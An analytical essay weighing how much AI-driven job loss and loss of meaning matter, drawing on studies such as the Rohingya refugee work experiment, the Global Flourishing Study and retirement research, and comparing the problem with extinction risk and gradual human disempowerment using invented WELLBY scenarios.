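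Kim and Scheller-Wolf, whose work Scripter discusses, argue that paid jobs give people the means to contribute on a scale they could never manage alone. A crane operator helps to feed a city because a company provides the crane, the schedule and the ships. If he loses that job to AI, he can still help a neighbour move house, but he may struggle to find another way to contribute on the same scale on his own.

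The damage also depends on what having a job means to people. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa describes permanent job loss as a kind of social death, in which people who live on benefits come to see themselves as "freeloaders". The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton link "deaths of despair" in the United States to the decline of a working-class way of life that depended on jobs. They think losing dignity, marriage and community causes more despair than losing money.

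### Work that a machine does better

People can also keep a job and lose much of what made it worthwhile. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a key part of meaningful work, and that automation can open "achievement gaps". For example, an engineer who used to design bridges might now check an AI system's designs against the building code and sign them. The bridges may be better, but she can take less credit for them because she no longer makes the decisions that make them good.

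Danaher and Nyholm treat this as the reverse of a more familiar puzzle about responsibility, which is that perhaps no human deserves the blame when a self-driving car kills someone. Similarly, if an AI system designs a superb bridge, perhaps no human deserves the credit. Knell and Rüther add that automation can take away the effort as well as the result, a loss they call a "striving gap". An engineer might miss the months of struggling with a difficult site even if she still got the credit for the bridge.

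Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that the argument is ambiguous. Its weak reading is that automation may open some achievement gaps, which doesn't imply that people will achieve less overall. The engineer could use the time she saves to attempt a kind of bridge that nobody has built before, though that becomes harder if the AI system is also better than she is at the new kind.

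Being surpassed by AI matters more for achievements that people value for their results than for those they value as human performances. Computers have played better chess than any human for about two decades, and people still play because they want to find out which of them is better. A medical researcher, however, wants a cure. If an AI system finds in an afternoon what would have taken her ten years, doing that work herself would add nothing for the patients.

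### No longer being needed

Many people matter to others for reasons unrelated to a job. A retired midwife may get calls at night from daughters and neighbours with sick babies. Once they have an AI system that answers at once and is right more often, the calls stop. She has the same income and skills, and her family still loves her, but nobody relies on her any more.

This route has a limit, because people often want a particular person and not just a service. A girl at a school concert looks for her father in the audience, and someone who knew more than he does could not take his place. The people most at risk are those whose place in other people's lives depends mainly on being useful.

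### Letting AI choose

An AI assistant that knows its user well might make better choices than she would. She might begin by letting it plan her meals, then ask it which degree to take, where to live and whom to marry. Even if each answer improved her life, she could feel after twenty years that she had followed somebody else's plan. Scripter mentions the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry that relying on AI can mean giving up the human task of creating oneself.

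Samuel Mortimer argues that work becomes meaningful through the worker's commitment to it, whatever the work is like. Someone who follows an AI assistant's advice because that is easiest has made no commitment. But people often commit to things they didn't choose. A woman who inherits a farm may come to care about it more than any career she would have picked. Mortimer's account suggests that delegating to AI would do the most harm to people who never make the results their own, and it is hard to predict how many people would be like that.

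### From no paid work to no necessary effort

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes a world without paid work from one in which people hardly need to make any effort. If machines did every job, people would still have practical reasons to exercise, bring up their children and learn a language before moving abroad. More advanced technology could remove those reasons too. A drug could keep people fit, robots could care for children more skilfully than parents do, and a device could translate every conversation. Effort would then no longer be instrumental, meaning that people would not need it to get other things they wanted.

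This would weaken the most common answer to job losses, that people can find purpose in their homes, hobbies and communities. A volunteer who cooks for housebound neighbours has a purpose because they need the food. If machines fed everyone perfectly, she could cook only for the pleasure of it, or because her neighbours liked having a meal from her. Some activities would still have a point, such as keeping a promise in person or playing the violin for its own sake.

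Scripter also reports some of Bostrom's reasons for thinking that the losses might be smaller or come later. People might keep working indefinitely because they developed new desires, took on ambitious projects or competed for status. And joblessness might not cause the harm it does today if nobody had worked for a long time, since nobody would feel like a failure for lacking a job. This last argument seems right about shame but is less convincing about the loss of being needed, which could hurt people even if everyone shared it.

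No existing society is close to losing the need for effort, so evidence about the size of the harm comes almost entirely from people without paid work.

### Do leisure, care, games and community suffice?

Several writers think people could manage well without jobs. Max Tegmark points out that sports, hobbies, learning, families, clubs and religious organisations already give people meaning and self-esteem. Cordasco and Véliz suggest that people could take pride in games and civic affairs. Danaher argues that paid work is generally bad for people, partly because it places them in hierarchies and limits their autonomy, so automation could free them for something better. Daniel Susskind thinks work gives people meaning largely because they spend so much of their lives doing it, so they might find meaning in other things if they spent their time on those instead.

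Scripter accepts that these other sources of meaning exist, that some may be better than work, and that the link between work and meaning could change. But he argues that many people who lose their jobs will still be unable to draw on these sources, partly because of the society they live in. Where people treat a steady job as proof of being a respectable adult, a laid-off accountant who takes up the cello may still feel ashamed of being unemployed. In a society without jobs, he could play the cello without that shame.

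People also build up their sources of meaning over many years. Scripter uses Bernard Williams's idea of a "ground project", an undertaking so central to someone's life that it gives them a reason to go on living. His example is long-haul truckers who identify with life on the road. If self-driving trucks replaced them, they could coach a football team or join a choir, but they might not care about either, and they might lack the skills to enjoy them. Scripter calls this the "accessibility problem".

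AI could make the problem worse by acting quickly and on a large scale. Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning in one person's life a "meaning whack", and the loss of a whole kind of source a "meaning wipe". A trucker whose employer goes bankrupt suffers only the whack and can look for another firm. If every firm switches to self-driving trucks in the same two years, he suffers both. This could happen even if the economy created as many jobs as it destroyed, because the new jobs might be far away or feel beneath him.

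This is a good answer to anyone who says there is no need to worry because people have hobbies. It also explains why a basic income, which Scripter thinks may be necessary, would make up for only part of the loss. But it doesn't show how large the loss would be. The argument would hold whether most displaced workers recovered within a year or most never recovered. Scripter applies it only to a transitional era, when jobs are disappearing but society still revolves around them, and he accepts that people can form new identities, sometimes suddenly.

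His two explanations also suggest that different people would be harmed. A trucker of 55 has an established identity to lose, while a graduate of 22 who can't find a first job has hardly begun to form one. But the graduate may spend decades in a society that judges people by their work. Scripter cites a 2025 Stanford study that found signs of AI displacing entry-level workers, so people like the graduate may feel the effects first.

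### Paid work compared with cash in a refugee camp

People who lose a job usually lose their wages as well, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from lacking work. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues separated the two in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees aged 18 to 45 in Bangladesh. The refugees had fled Myanmar and could not legally take formal jobs, and only 11% had worked in the previous month. They spent an average of eight hours a day on leisure such as napping or sitting idle.

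The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. The workers worked about three days a week for eight weeks and earned about $5.30 a week. On each working day they walked around their part of the camp four times and counted what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in total. The cash group received the same amount for answering a weekly survey, and a control group received $0.60 for answering it. Because the workers and the cash group had the same income, any difference between them shows what the work itself added.

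The researchers combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, control over one's life and stability into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash raised it by only 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. Work also reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. By comparison, refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence in Myanmar were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than the others at the start of the study.

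The workers seem to have noticed the benefit. After eight weeks, 69% were willing to work another week without pay, and most of those would turn down an easier activity that paid about $2.50 in order to keep working.

Hussam and colleagues also found strong evidence that the job made people feel more valuable to their families, but little evidence that social contact or serving the community explained the job's benefit. The cash group brought home just as much money, so earning it may have mattered more than having it. This fits the idea that people suffer when others no longer need them. The explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly vary these features of the job.

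The experiment is strong evidence that work can do people good even when they would get the money anyway. It also casts some doubt on the claim that joblessness hurts only when other people have jobs, because hardly anyone in the camp had one. But these refugees had grown up in a society where adults worked, and had been in the camp for only about two years. Because jobs there were so rare, having one may also have given them a special status.

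The refugees' situation was very different from life in a rich, automated society. The researchers found signs of depression in 78% of the sample, and the refugees could not move freely or easily find other worthwhile things to do. People with good schools, clubs and public transport might gain much less from a job. The job was also light and low-stress, so the result may not apply to night shifts in a warehouse. Giving unemployed people eight weeks of work is not the exact reverse of permanently taking jobs from people who have them. The researchers advise caution in applying their results to other places and kinds of work. Their index also did not measure meaning separately, although self-worth comes close.

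### People without jobs

In the 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian town that had lost its industry. Hussam and colleagues quote a woman there who wanted her factory job back and said, "It's not only for the money". In some ways Marienthal resembles mass automation more than the refugee camp does, because a whole community lost its work. But its residents also lost their wages, during a worldwide depression.

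*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries. It calculated a score from 0 to 10 from twelve questions about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The two questions about meaning are whether people feel that what they do is worthwhile and whether they understand their purpose in life.

| Employment status | Average flourishing score |
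|---|---|
| Retired | 7.32 |
| Self-employed | 7.28 |
| Working for an employer | 7.20 |
| Student | 7.10 |
| Homemaker | 7.05 |
| Unemployed and looking for a job | 6.51 |

Job seekers score 0.69 points below people who work for an employer. The lack of a paid job can't explain the whole gap, because retired people and homemakers don't have one either and score well above job seekers. Retirees and homemakers have roles that other people recognise, and many have a pension or a partner's income, whereas job seekers want a job they don't have.

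The 0.69-point gap includes the effects of lost income. VanderWeele and colleagues get generally similar results when they leave out the two questions about financial worries, so those answers alone don't produce the gap. But poverty can also harm people's health, happiness and relationships, which the remaining questions cover. Causation may also run the other way, since a depressed or sick person is more likely to lose a job and less likely to find another. So the gap probably overstates the average harm unemployment does other than through lost income.

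The gap also varies between countries, from 1.50 points in the United States to 0.09 in Kenya. This supports Susskind's view that the importance of work depends on the society. The variation could also reflect differences in family support, in informal work or in who becomes unemployed. An estimate from American data alone could greatly exaggerate the harm elsewhere.

People who attend religious services more than once a week score 7.67, while those who never attend score 6.86. That gap of 0.81 points is slightly larger than the one between employees and job seekers. VanderWeele and colleagues say that other studies suggest both employment and religious attendance help people to flourish, though their own figures only describe differences between groups. The religion gap could support the view that other sources of meaning can replace work, but Case and Deaton observe that religious communities,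 unions and family life have declined in the United States, where the jobs gap is largest. Many Americans who lost their work would therefore have fewer other sources of meaning.

### What happens when people retire

Retirement is a more direct test of Scripter's argument, because retirees leave jobs they may have built their lives around. In simple comparisons, they report a lower sense of purpose than people who still work. Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, found this difference between fully retired and working people in a survey of 558 people in Hawaii with an average age of 60. But illness can push people into retirement and also lower their sense of purpose, so the comparison doesn't show that retirement causes the difference.

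Yemiscigil and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, tried to remove this problem using a nationally representative panel of 8,113 American adults. Their method, instrumental variables, relied on the financial incentives in Social Security, the US public pension system. These incentives lead some people to retire when they otherwise would not. If the incentives affect purpose only by changing when people retire, researchers can use them to estimate the effect of retirement on purpose.

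The result reversed the usual finding, with retirement increasing people's sense of purpose. *Purpose in Life in Older Adults*, a systematic review, notes that the increase was clearest among people of low socioeconomic status in their early years of retirement. This gives some support to Danaher's claim that automation could free people from bad jobs. It also shows that people who have worked for decades can often find purpose outside work, which counts against a strong version of the accessibility problem.

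But retirement is a gentle way to stop working. People see it coming for years, their friends retire at about the same time, and society treats it as a reward. They receive a pension and can look back on a finished career. A programmer who loses her profession at 35 has none of these advantages, and the situation of a teenager who expects never to have a profession is different from both. The study also measures the effect only on people whose decision to retire depended on the incentives. A surgeon who loves her work and retires only because her hands shake may react very differently.

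A few hours of work may be enough to preserve much of the benefit. In Best and Hill's survey, people who had partly retired reported about as much purpose as those who were still working. The refugees in the experiment worked only about seven and a half hours a week. If automation reduced the total amount of work, sharing the remaining hours among many people might protect purpose better than giving a few people full-time jobs. The evidence is thin, because healthier or more purposeful people may be more likely to choose part-time work, and the experiment did not compare short weeks with long ones.

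### Why poor countries report more meaning

If AI makes countries much richer, comparing rich and poor countries today may help us predict how it would affect meaning. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2014) used Gallup World Poll data from 132 countries. People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to find their lives meaningful. Religion explained part of the difference in meaning, even after the researchers controlled for education, fertility and individualism.

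*Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a research synthesis, reports a correlation of −0.33, on a scale from −1 to 1, between countries' average meaning and average life satisfaction. Countries with higher average meaning therefore tended to have lower average satisfaction. Among individuals, the relationship is positive, so people who find their lives more meaningful are usually more satisfied. Both results can hold because the people with the greatest sense of meaning in each country can be the most satisfied there, even if the country as a whole is poor and its average satisfaction is low.

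VanderWeele and colleagues also found that meaning was lower where economic output per person was higher, across their 22 countries. They stress that they do not claim growth reduces meaning. The Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*, a press release about the study by Oishi and Diener, does claim that people lose a sense of meaning as countries become richer. Comparing different countries doesn't establish this. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same countries as their incomes rose.

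Even if past growth were proven to affect meaning, that would be an uncertain guide to the effect of AI. Countries became rich through industries that employed most adults, while AI could make them rich without doing so. Poor countries also differ from rich ones in family life, in how dangerous everyday life is, and in how people understand translated survey questions. The finding is still a good reason to measure meaning separately from life satisfaction.

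### Severity, duration and numbers

The earlier example supposed a half-point fall in life satisfaction among 100 million people. Employees score an average of 0.69 points higher than job seekers. If losing work lowered each person's score by that much, about 72 million of the 100 million would have to lose their work to produce the half-point fall. At the American gap of 1.50 points, 33 million would be enough. Both figures treat the flourishing score as life satisfaction and assume that job loss causes the whole gap. Half a point is therefore a large fall for a whole population, though a person who loses a vocation could easily suffer a larger one.

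For some people the effect would be close to zero or positive, as it was on average for the Americans who retired because of pension incentives. The harm would probably be greatest for people who identify with the job they lose, have few other ties, and live in a society that still expects them to work. Meaning could also fall by more than the flourishing scores do, since only two of the twelve questions are about it.

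There is much less evidence about how long the harm would last. Hussam and colleagues provided work for eight weeks, and the first results of the Global Flourishing Study describe people at a single point in time. Scripter's argument suggests that many people who lost their vocations would need years to recover, and that some never would. If children who grew up without jobs found meaning elsewhere, as Susskind expects, the worst of the harm might last for one generation. It could last much longer if most other effort also became unnecessary, or if institutions prevented people from taking back useful roles.

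The number of people affected is also uncertain. Scripter cites a 2018 McKinsey estimate that automation could displace 400 million workers by 2030 in a middle scenario, and 800 million in a high one. The estimate is much older than today's AI systems, and it includes workers who would soon find other jobs. If we guess that a quarter of the 400 million would lose something central to their lives, then 100 million people would suffer a serious loss of meaning.

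These invented scenarios show how much the uncertainties matter when combined. The last column uses the earlier rate of 280 WELLBYs per death, where one WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one year.

| Scenario | People affected | Fall in life satisfaction | Duration | Total loss in WELLBYs | Equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 million | 0.2 points | 2 years | 8 million | About 29,000 |
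| Middle | 100 million | 0.7 points | 10 years | 700 million | 2.5 million |
| Severe | 800 million | 1.5 points | 40 years | 48 billion | About 170 million |

The severe scenario is 6,000 times as bad as the mild one, and the studies described here don't rule out either. But the severe scenario requires several pessimistic assumptions to all be true, including a worldwide gap as large as the American one and almost no recovery for 40 years, so it is much less likely than any one of those assumptions alone.

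How long the harm lasts may be the easiest of the three uncertainties to reduce soon. The Global Flourishing Study plans to survey the same people every year for five years. Researchers could compare people in occupations that AI takes over with similar people in other occupations, to see whether the first group's sense of purpose falls and how quickly it returns.

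## Arguments for ranking loss of meaning high or low

When estimates of a harm differ by a factor of 6,000, two people can read the same studies and rank the harm at opposite ends of a list. They often argue about whether the problem can wait while more dangerous ones are addressed, and whether anyone could do much about it, with little reference to the estimates.

### Where Dario Amodei places purpose

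Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written about the question twice. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), his essay on the good that AI could do, has sections on biology, neuroscience, economic development, and peace and governance, followed by a final section called "Work and meaning". Amodei begins that section by supposing that everything in the first four has gone well. Yet he calls this question "more difficult than the others", because it depends on how whole societies reorganise themselves, which is hard to predict. He says he kept the section short because he lacked clear answers, and that he takes the subject seriously.

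In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he turns to the risks. He imagines that 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel prizewinner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, and considers what a national security adviser should worry about. He sorts the worries into five categories:

1. AI systems with hostile goals of their own
2. people who use AI to cause destruction
3. governments or companies that use AI to seize power
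4. economic disruption
5. indirect effects

Amodei puts purpose in the fifth category, which he calls a "catchall for unknown unknowns". It is the last of his three examples, after rapid advances in biology and unhealthy changes in how people live.

Amodei doesn't say that he lists risks in order of importance, so where loss of purpose appears in his list is weak evidence of how he ranks it. The amount of detail he gives each risk is better evidence. He suggests responding to unemployment with better data, different choices by employers, philanthropy and progressive taxation, but his response to loss of purpose is one paragraph and the hope that AI will help.

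He also splits the problem between categories, much as the MIT researchers did. He imagines an AI system that tells people what to do at every moment, leaving them with good lives but without freedom or "any pride of accomplishment". That would be a loss of meaning by the definition used here, but he classifies it as an unhealthy change. His paragraph about purpose, read alone, therefore understates how much the subject worries him.

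### Reasons for a low rank

The simplest argument for a low rank is that humanity has to survive before it can flourish. Ord and many longtermists make this argument, and Amodei's order fits it. It is a good guide for donors, who can move money from one cause to another overnight, but a worse guide to what people should work on. A sociologist of religion can't easily become a virologist, and if she gave up studying purpose, she might not make anyone safer.

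Amodei also expects people to adapt. He suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting and its rituals, and would have seen no purpose in our well-fed societies. He observes that most people today aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem bothered by it. They enjoy swimming, video games and time with friends, none of which produces economic value. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. By 2026 he was calling purpose "a matter of attitude" and arguing that society must break the link between self-worth and economic value.

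The comparison with hunter-gatherers shows that the descendants of people who lost one way of life can find meaning in another, but it doesn't show that the people who lost it ever did, so it doesn't fully support his view. The rise in purpose among some American retirees is better evidence.

Amodei's point about not being the best also holds only while people can't turn to the better performer instead. The midwife in the earlier example stopped getting calls once her neighbours had an AI system. Relationships may not be a reliable source of meaning either, since Amodei himself worries about people who fall in love with AI systems or become addicted to them.

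Some people treat loss of meaning as a problem we would be lucky to have, because it arises only if AI goes well. Amodei introduces the subject this way in both of his essays. But this condition lowers the expected harm only in proportion to the chance that AI goes badly. If humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding the worse dangers, the expected harm from lost meaning falls by a fifth, which would rarely change the problem's rank. If the chance is 5%, the expected harm falls to a twentieth, so the argument should persuade pessimists much more than it persuades Amodei, who thinks the odds are good. It is also doubtful that the problem arises only if AI goes well, because a translator can lose her sense of purpose to existing systems, years before anyone knows how AI will turn out.

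A better reason for a low rank is that outsiders may be unable to help. A foundation can't buy people a sense of purpose the way it can buy them vaccines. Amodei thinks questions about how society is organised tend to resolve themselves over time, through many separate decisions. In his later essay, he hopes trustworthy AI systems will help prevent such problems, which is a version of the argument for leaving problems to advanced AI.

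Outsiders can still influence those separate decisions. Amodei wants AI companies to steer clients towards doing more with the same staff rather than the same work with fewer, which would keep more people in useful roles. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that more than half of each group in a King's College London survey (the public, workers, employers and students) backed guaranteed retraining for workers displaced by AI. But retraining helps only if AI can't soon do the new jobs too.

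### Reasons for a high rank

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, worries more about purpose than about money. He told Bloomberg so at Davos in 2026 and called for "some new great philosophers", according to Stellar Moments, a site that summarises talks and interviews. The site also reports that he said in a panel discussion at the same meeting that distributing wealth might be easier than replacing the meaning people get from work. Amodei had written the opposite in 2024, that the economic problem looked harder than the problem of meaning. Both men expect AI to surpass human abilities in all areas, so they seem to disagree mainly about people and institutions.

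Hassabis does not rank purpose above safety. Reece (2026) quotes a July post in which Hassabis lists meaning among the questions that would remain "even if we solve these hard technical challenges". He is also optimistic about meaning, because people already devote themselves to art and extreme sports. If meaning is harder to solve than distribution, it should rank lower on tractability, but that difficulty also suggests the problem is unlikely to solve itself.

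The best support for his worry is that even perfectly safe AI could change what nearly everyone does all day. If the life satisfaction of five billion people fell by only 0.02 points for ten years, the loss would be a billion WELLBYs, more than in the earlier middle scenario, where 100 million people lost 0.7 points each. But a national survey of 1,000 people could easily miss a change several times as large. This makes it easy to claim a tiny effect on billions of people, in either direction, that nobody can check.

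Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, is about AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its theme as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers, which suggests a comparison between AI and the Industrial Revolution. He has also launched a commission on AI. ITPro reports his concern that people will become "passive consumers of unthought thoughts and anonymous products without ownership or love". This concern covers much of what loss of meaning involves, including for people who keep their incomes.

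*In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the US bishops' conference (USCCB), quotes a statement that the Church brings to the debate the belief that "every person is unique and irreplaceable". If that is true, no machine can take away a person's worth by doing their job better. People could still stop believing in their own worth, and employers and governments could stop respecting it. A Catholic could therefore consider the danger serious but think that the Church has offered the main remedy, a community that treats people as irreplaceable, for two thousand years.

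A humanist can accept most of this without the theology, and Amodei's wish to separate self-worth from economic value is close to it. But people rarely change such attitudes by deciding to. They learn them in families, schools and congregations, so a humanist who agrees with Amodei has a reason to support such institutions. Neither view requires ranking loss of purpose above pandemics. Leo's choice of subject shows that he gives high priority to AI as a whole, which is broader than loss of meaning.

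Some people argue that a future without purpose would not be worth securing. MacAskill's formula partly supports this view, because survival adds no value if the future is worth nothing. But the argument requires friendship, knowledge and pleasure to be nearly worthless without a sense of purpose, and most people who have enjoyed a summer with no particular aim would deny that. Extinction would also end any chance of finding a purpose later, while survivors could still look for one unless institutions or values became locked in.

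### How people could gradually lose their influence

Loss of meaning would deserve a much higher rank if it contributed to an existential catastrophe. It would most likely do so through gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today mainly because they depend on people. Citizens exert some control deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems can't run without their labour and thought. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

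Workers earn wages and spend them, so companies make what workers want. Labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. If companies replaced workers with AI, by default most of the money would go to someone other than workers, and companies would have less reason to make things for people. A company that kept humans in charge on principle would lose to faster competitors.

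States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. A ruler who treats the public too badly risks soldiers mutinying or refusing to fire on a crowd. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and kept order with machines would not depend on its citizens for money or force. Elections might continue, but officials would have less to lose by ignoring the results.

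Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too. AI systems could write, recommend and eventually consume songs, stories and ideologies, and a harmful ideology could then outlast its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome in which human culture as a whole flourishes but becomes marginal. Similarly, many Indigenous artists in North America use modern tools to produce remarkable work, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

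Each of these losses can speed up the others. Suppose a state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payments replace lost wages, but citizens now depend on the state instead of funding it, so they have less leverage when it mistreats them. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that making individual AI systems obey their designers would not be enough.

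However, people have other protections besides the state's dependence on their labour. Pensioners in democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after oil made it rich. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that Norway had human officials and strong institutions before it found oil. Even so, both cases suggest that laws and habits can preserve people's influence for some time after the original reason for it has gone.

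### Whether to work on purpose, jobs or power

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with influence, and people can have either influence or purpose without the other. If both decline together, funders need to know why, because the cause affects what they should fund.

AI could cause loss of meaning and loss of influence separately. When a port automates its cranes, the operators lose the power to strike and the sense that they help to feed a city. Giving them shares in the port would restore some of their power but little of their purpose. In that case, analysts should score the two losses separately and credit any work on their common cause, such as keeping people in useful jobs, with reducing both. Suppose a jobs programme prevents 3 units of lost meaning and 4 units of lost influence, while a community programme at the same price prevents 5 units of lost meaning. The jobs programme does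 more good, with a total of 7 units against 5, but an analyst who looked only at meaning would choose the community programme.

People could also lose their sense of purpose because they have lost influence. A town councillor may stop seeing any point in her work if an AI system settles every question before the council meets. A hobby would not restore her influence, so funders should focus on power and autonomy. Listing loss of meaning separately would also risk counting the same harm twice.

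Conversely, a loss of meaning could weaken people's will to resist other harms. People who see no point in their own efforts might stop voting, organising or learning how their government works, and leave it all to AI. Leo raises a similar worry about passive consumers. Marienthal offers some evidence for this, as residents borrowed fewer library books and took less part in politics after the factory closed, although they had far more free time. But their poverty may explain some of this, and lost purpose can make people angry instead of passive. In the King's College London survey, one in five people expected AI to lead to civil unrest.

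Loss of meaning could be a much more important problem if it contributes to disempowerment. If, for example, it raised the chance of permanent disempowerment from 5% to 6%, preventing it would remove a percentage point of existential risk. Longtermists would value that far more than preventing the loss of life satisfaction. They would then have reason to rank work on loss of meaning near the top of their lists, even if they cared little about meaning for its own sake. Nobody has shown that the effect is anywhere near this large.

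Researchers could test which explanation fits best by following the same people as AI enters their workplaces and councils, and recording whether their sense of purpose or their participation falls first. They could also repeat the refugee camp experiment elsewhere and check whether people given work attend more public meetings than people given only cash. All three explanations may be partly true, in which case measuring the size of each effect matters more than choosing between them.

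### What the work would consist of

Several groups already do relevant work, though few would describe it as preventing AI from causing a loss of meaning.

| Type of work | What it would involve | Who does something similar now |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Asking the same people about purpose before and after AI takes over their work | The Global Flourishing Study, for the general population |
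| Trials | Comparing paid work, volunteering and cash | Hussam and colleagues, in one refugee camp |
| Design of AI systems | Checking that assistants leave users with choices and achievements of their own | AI companies, through the rules for how their models behave |
| Ideas and public debate | Working out which human roles are worth keeping, and why | Philosophers such as Scripter, and religious bodies |
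| Local institutions | Supporting clubs, schools and congregations that rely on people | Charities, governments and churches, mostly for other reasons |

The Church has been talking to technology companies for longer than most funders have. The USCCB reports that the Minerva Dialogues have brought church leaders together with executives from companies such as Google and LinkedIn for nearly a decade. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the presentation of the encyclical. Such meetings may change how executives think, but it is hard to tell how much they affect products.

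Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the related problem of lost human influence by tracking AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions, and how much widely consumed culture people still create. Surveys of people's sense of purpose could be run at the same time for little extra cost, and would help researchers work out how loss of influence and loss of meaning are connected.

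How neglected the problem looks depends on whether we count indirect work. There seems to be no published estimate of the people or money devoted to AI and loss of meaning, and probably few people specialise in it. But the problem looks far less neglected if we include religious organisations, to which Americans alone give more than $100 billion a year.

Tractability may be the bigger obstacle. Suppose a community programme costs $1,000 per person per year and raises life satisfaction by half a point, a very good result. The donor's $100 million would pay for 100,000 people for a year and produce 50,000 WELLBYs, equivalent to preventing about 180 deaths. With the same money, the biosecurity group could match that by lowering the chance of a pandemic that kills a million people by 0.018 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.982%. A donor who thinks the group can reduce the risk by more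 than that should fund it instead.

Research could be a much better investment than the programmes themselves. If governments spent $10 billion on the same programme, it would produce 5 million WELLBYs, and a $5 million study that made their spending 1% more effective would add 50,000. That is as much good as the donor's whole $100 million would do if spent directly. But the gain depends on governments both spending the money and acting on the findings. If the chance of both is below one in twenty, paying for the programmes directly would do more good per dollar.

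## Why rankings differ

Two donors could accept every formula described so far and still rank extinction and loss of meaning in opposite orders. They might disagree about facts, such as how likely extinction is or how fast AI will improve. They might hold different values, such as how much future people count or what makes a life good. Or they might use different methods, such as choosing a different time horizon, consulting different experts or ranking for a different purpose.

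### One comparison, several answers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI lowers the life satisfaction of 1 billion people by half a point for 20 years. The expected loss is 3 billion WELLBYs. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, who would each have lived another 40 years worth 5 points a year. That expected loss is 32 billion WELLBYs, more than ten times as much.

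Someone who accepts all of this except the 2% chance of extinction can reverse the order. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss from extinction falls to 1.6 billion, about half the loss from lost meaning. The two losses are equal when the chance of extinction is about 0.19%.

The order can also reverse when everyone agrees about the danger. Suppose extinction has a 2% chance but already gets 100 times the resources that loss of meaning does, and the two problems are equally tractable. Under the marginal-value formula, extinction's 32 billion is divided by 100, which gives 0.32 billion, compared with 3 billion for loss of meaning. An extra dollar therefore does about nine times as much good on loss of meaning. A risk manager ranking problems by the size of the risk and a funder ranking them by the value of an extra dollar could reach opposite orders and both be right.

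Counting future generations makes the loss from extinction much larger. Suppose that, if humanity survives, another 100 billion people will each live 80 years worth 5 WELLBYs a year. Extinction would then mean a further loss of 40 trillion WELLBYs, 25 times the loss to people now alive. The two columns before the verdict give expected losses in billions of WELLBYs, with the loss from extinction divided by 100 where extinction gets 100 times the resources.

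| Chance of extinction | Future people counted | Resources for extinction | Loss of meaning | Extinction | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | Ignored | 3 | 32 | Extinction |
| 0.1% | None | Ignored | 3 | 1.6 | Loss of meaning |
| 2% | None | 100 times as much | 3 | 0.32 | Loss of meaning |
| 0.1% | 100 billion | Ignored | 3 | 41.6 | Extinction |
| 2% | 100 billion | 100 times as much | 3 | 8.3 | Extinction |
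| 0.1% | 100 billion | 100 times as much | 3 | 0.42 | Loss of meaning |

The probability of extinction and the resources devoted to preventing it affect its ranking if there will be only 100 billion future people, but they hardly matter if there will be the 10 million billion that Bostrom thought Earth could support. In that case, extinction would rank first by a factor of more than 10,000, even at a 0.1% chance and with 100 times the resources.

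A fair comparison has to count future people on both sides, though. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that a loss of meaning, once it happened, became permanent and took half a point for life from each of the 100 billion future people, the expected loss from it would rise from 3 billion to 15 billion. Extinction in the fourth row would then be less than three times as bad as a loss of meaning, instead of 14 times.

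Counting the fall as half a point depends on a view about what makes life good. Someone who thinks satisfaction scores miss most of the value of purpose might count it as 3 points. The expected loss to people now alive would then be 18 billion, still below the 32 billion in the first row but much closer to it.

### How far apart the probabilities are

Real estimates of the chance of extinction fall on both sides of that 0.19%. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The median superforecaster gave a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI specialists thought this much more likely, and Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament figure of roughly 3%.

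In the invented comparison, a 3% chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 48 billion WELLBYs, and a 0.4% chance gives 6.4 billion. Extinction ranks first in both cases. But at 0.4%, an extra dollar would do more good on loss of meaning if extinction already had only a little over twice the resources that loss of meaning had.

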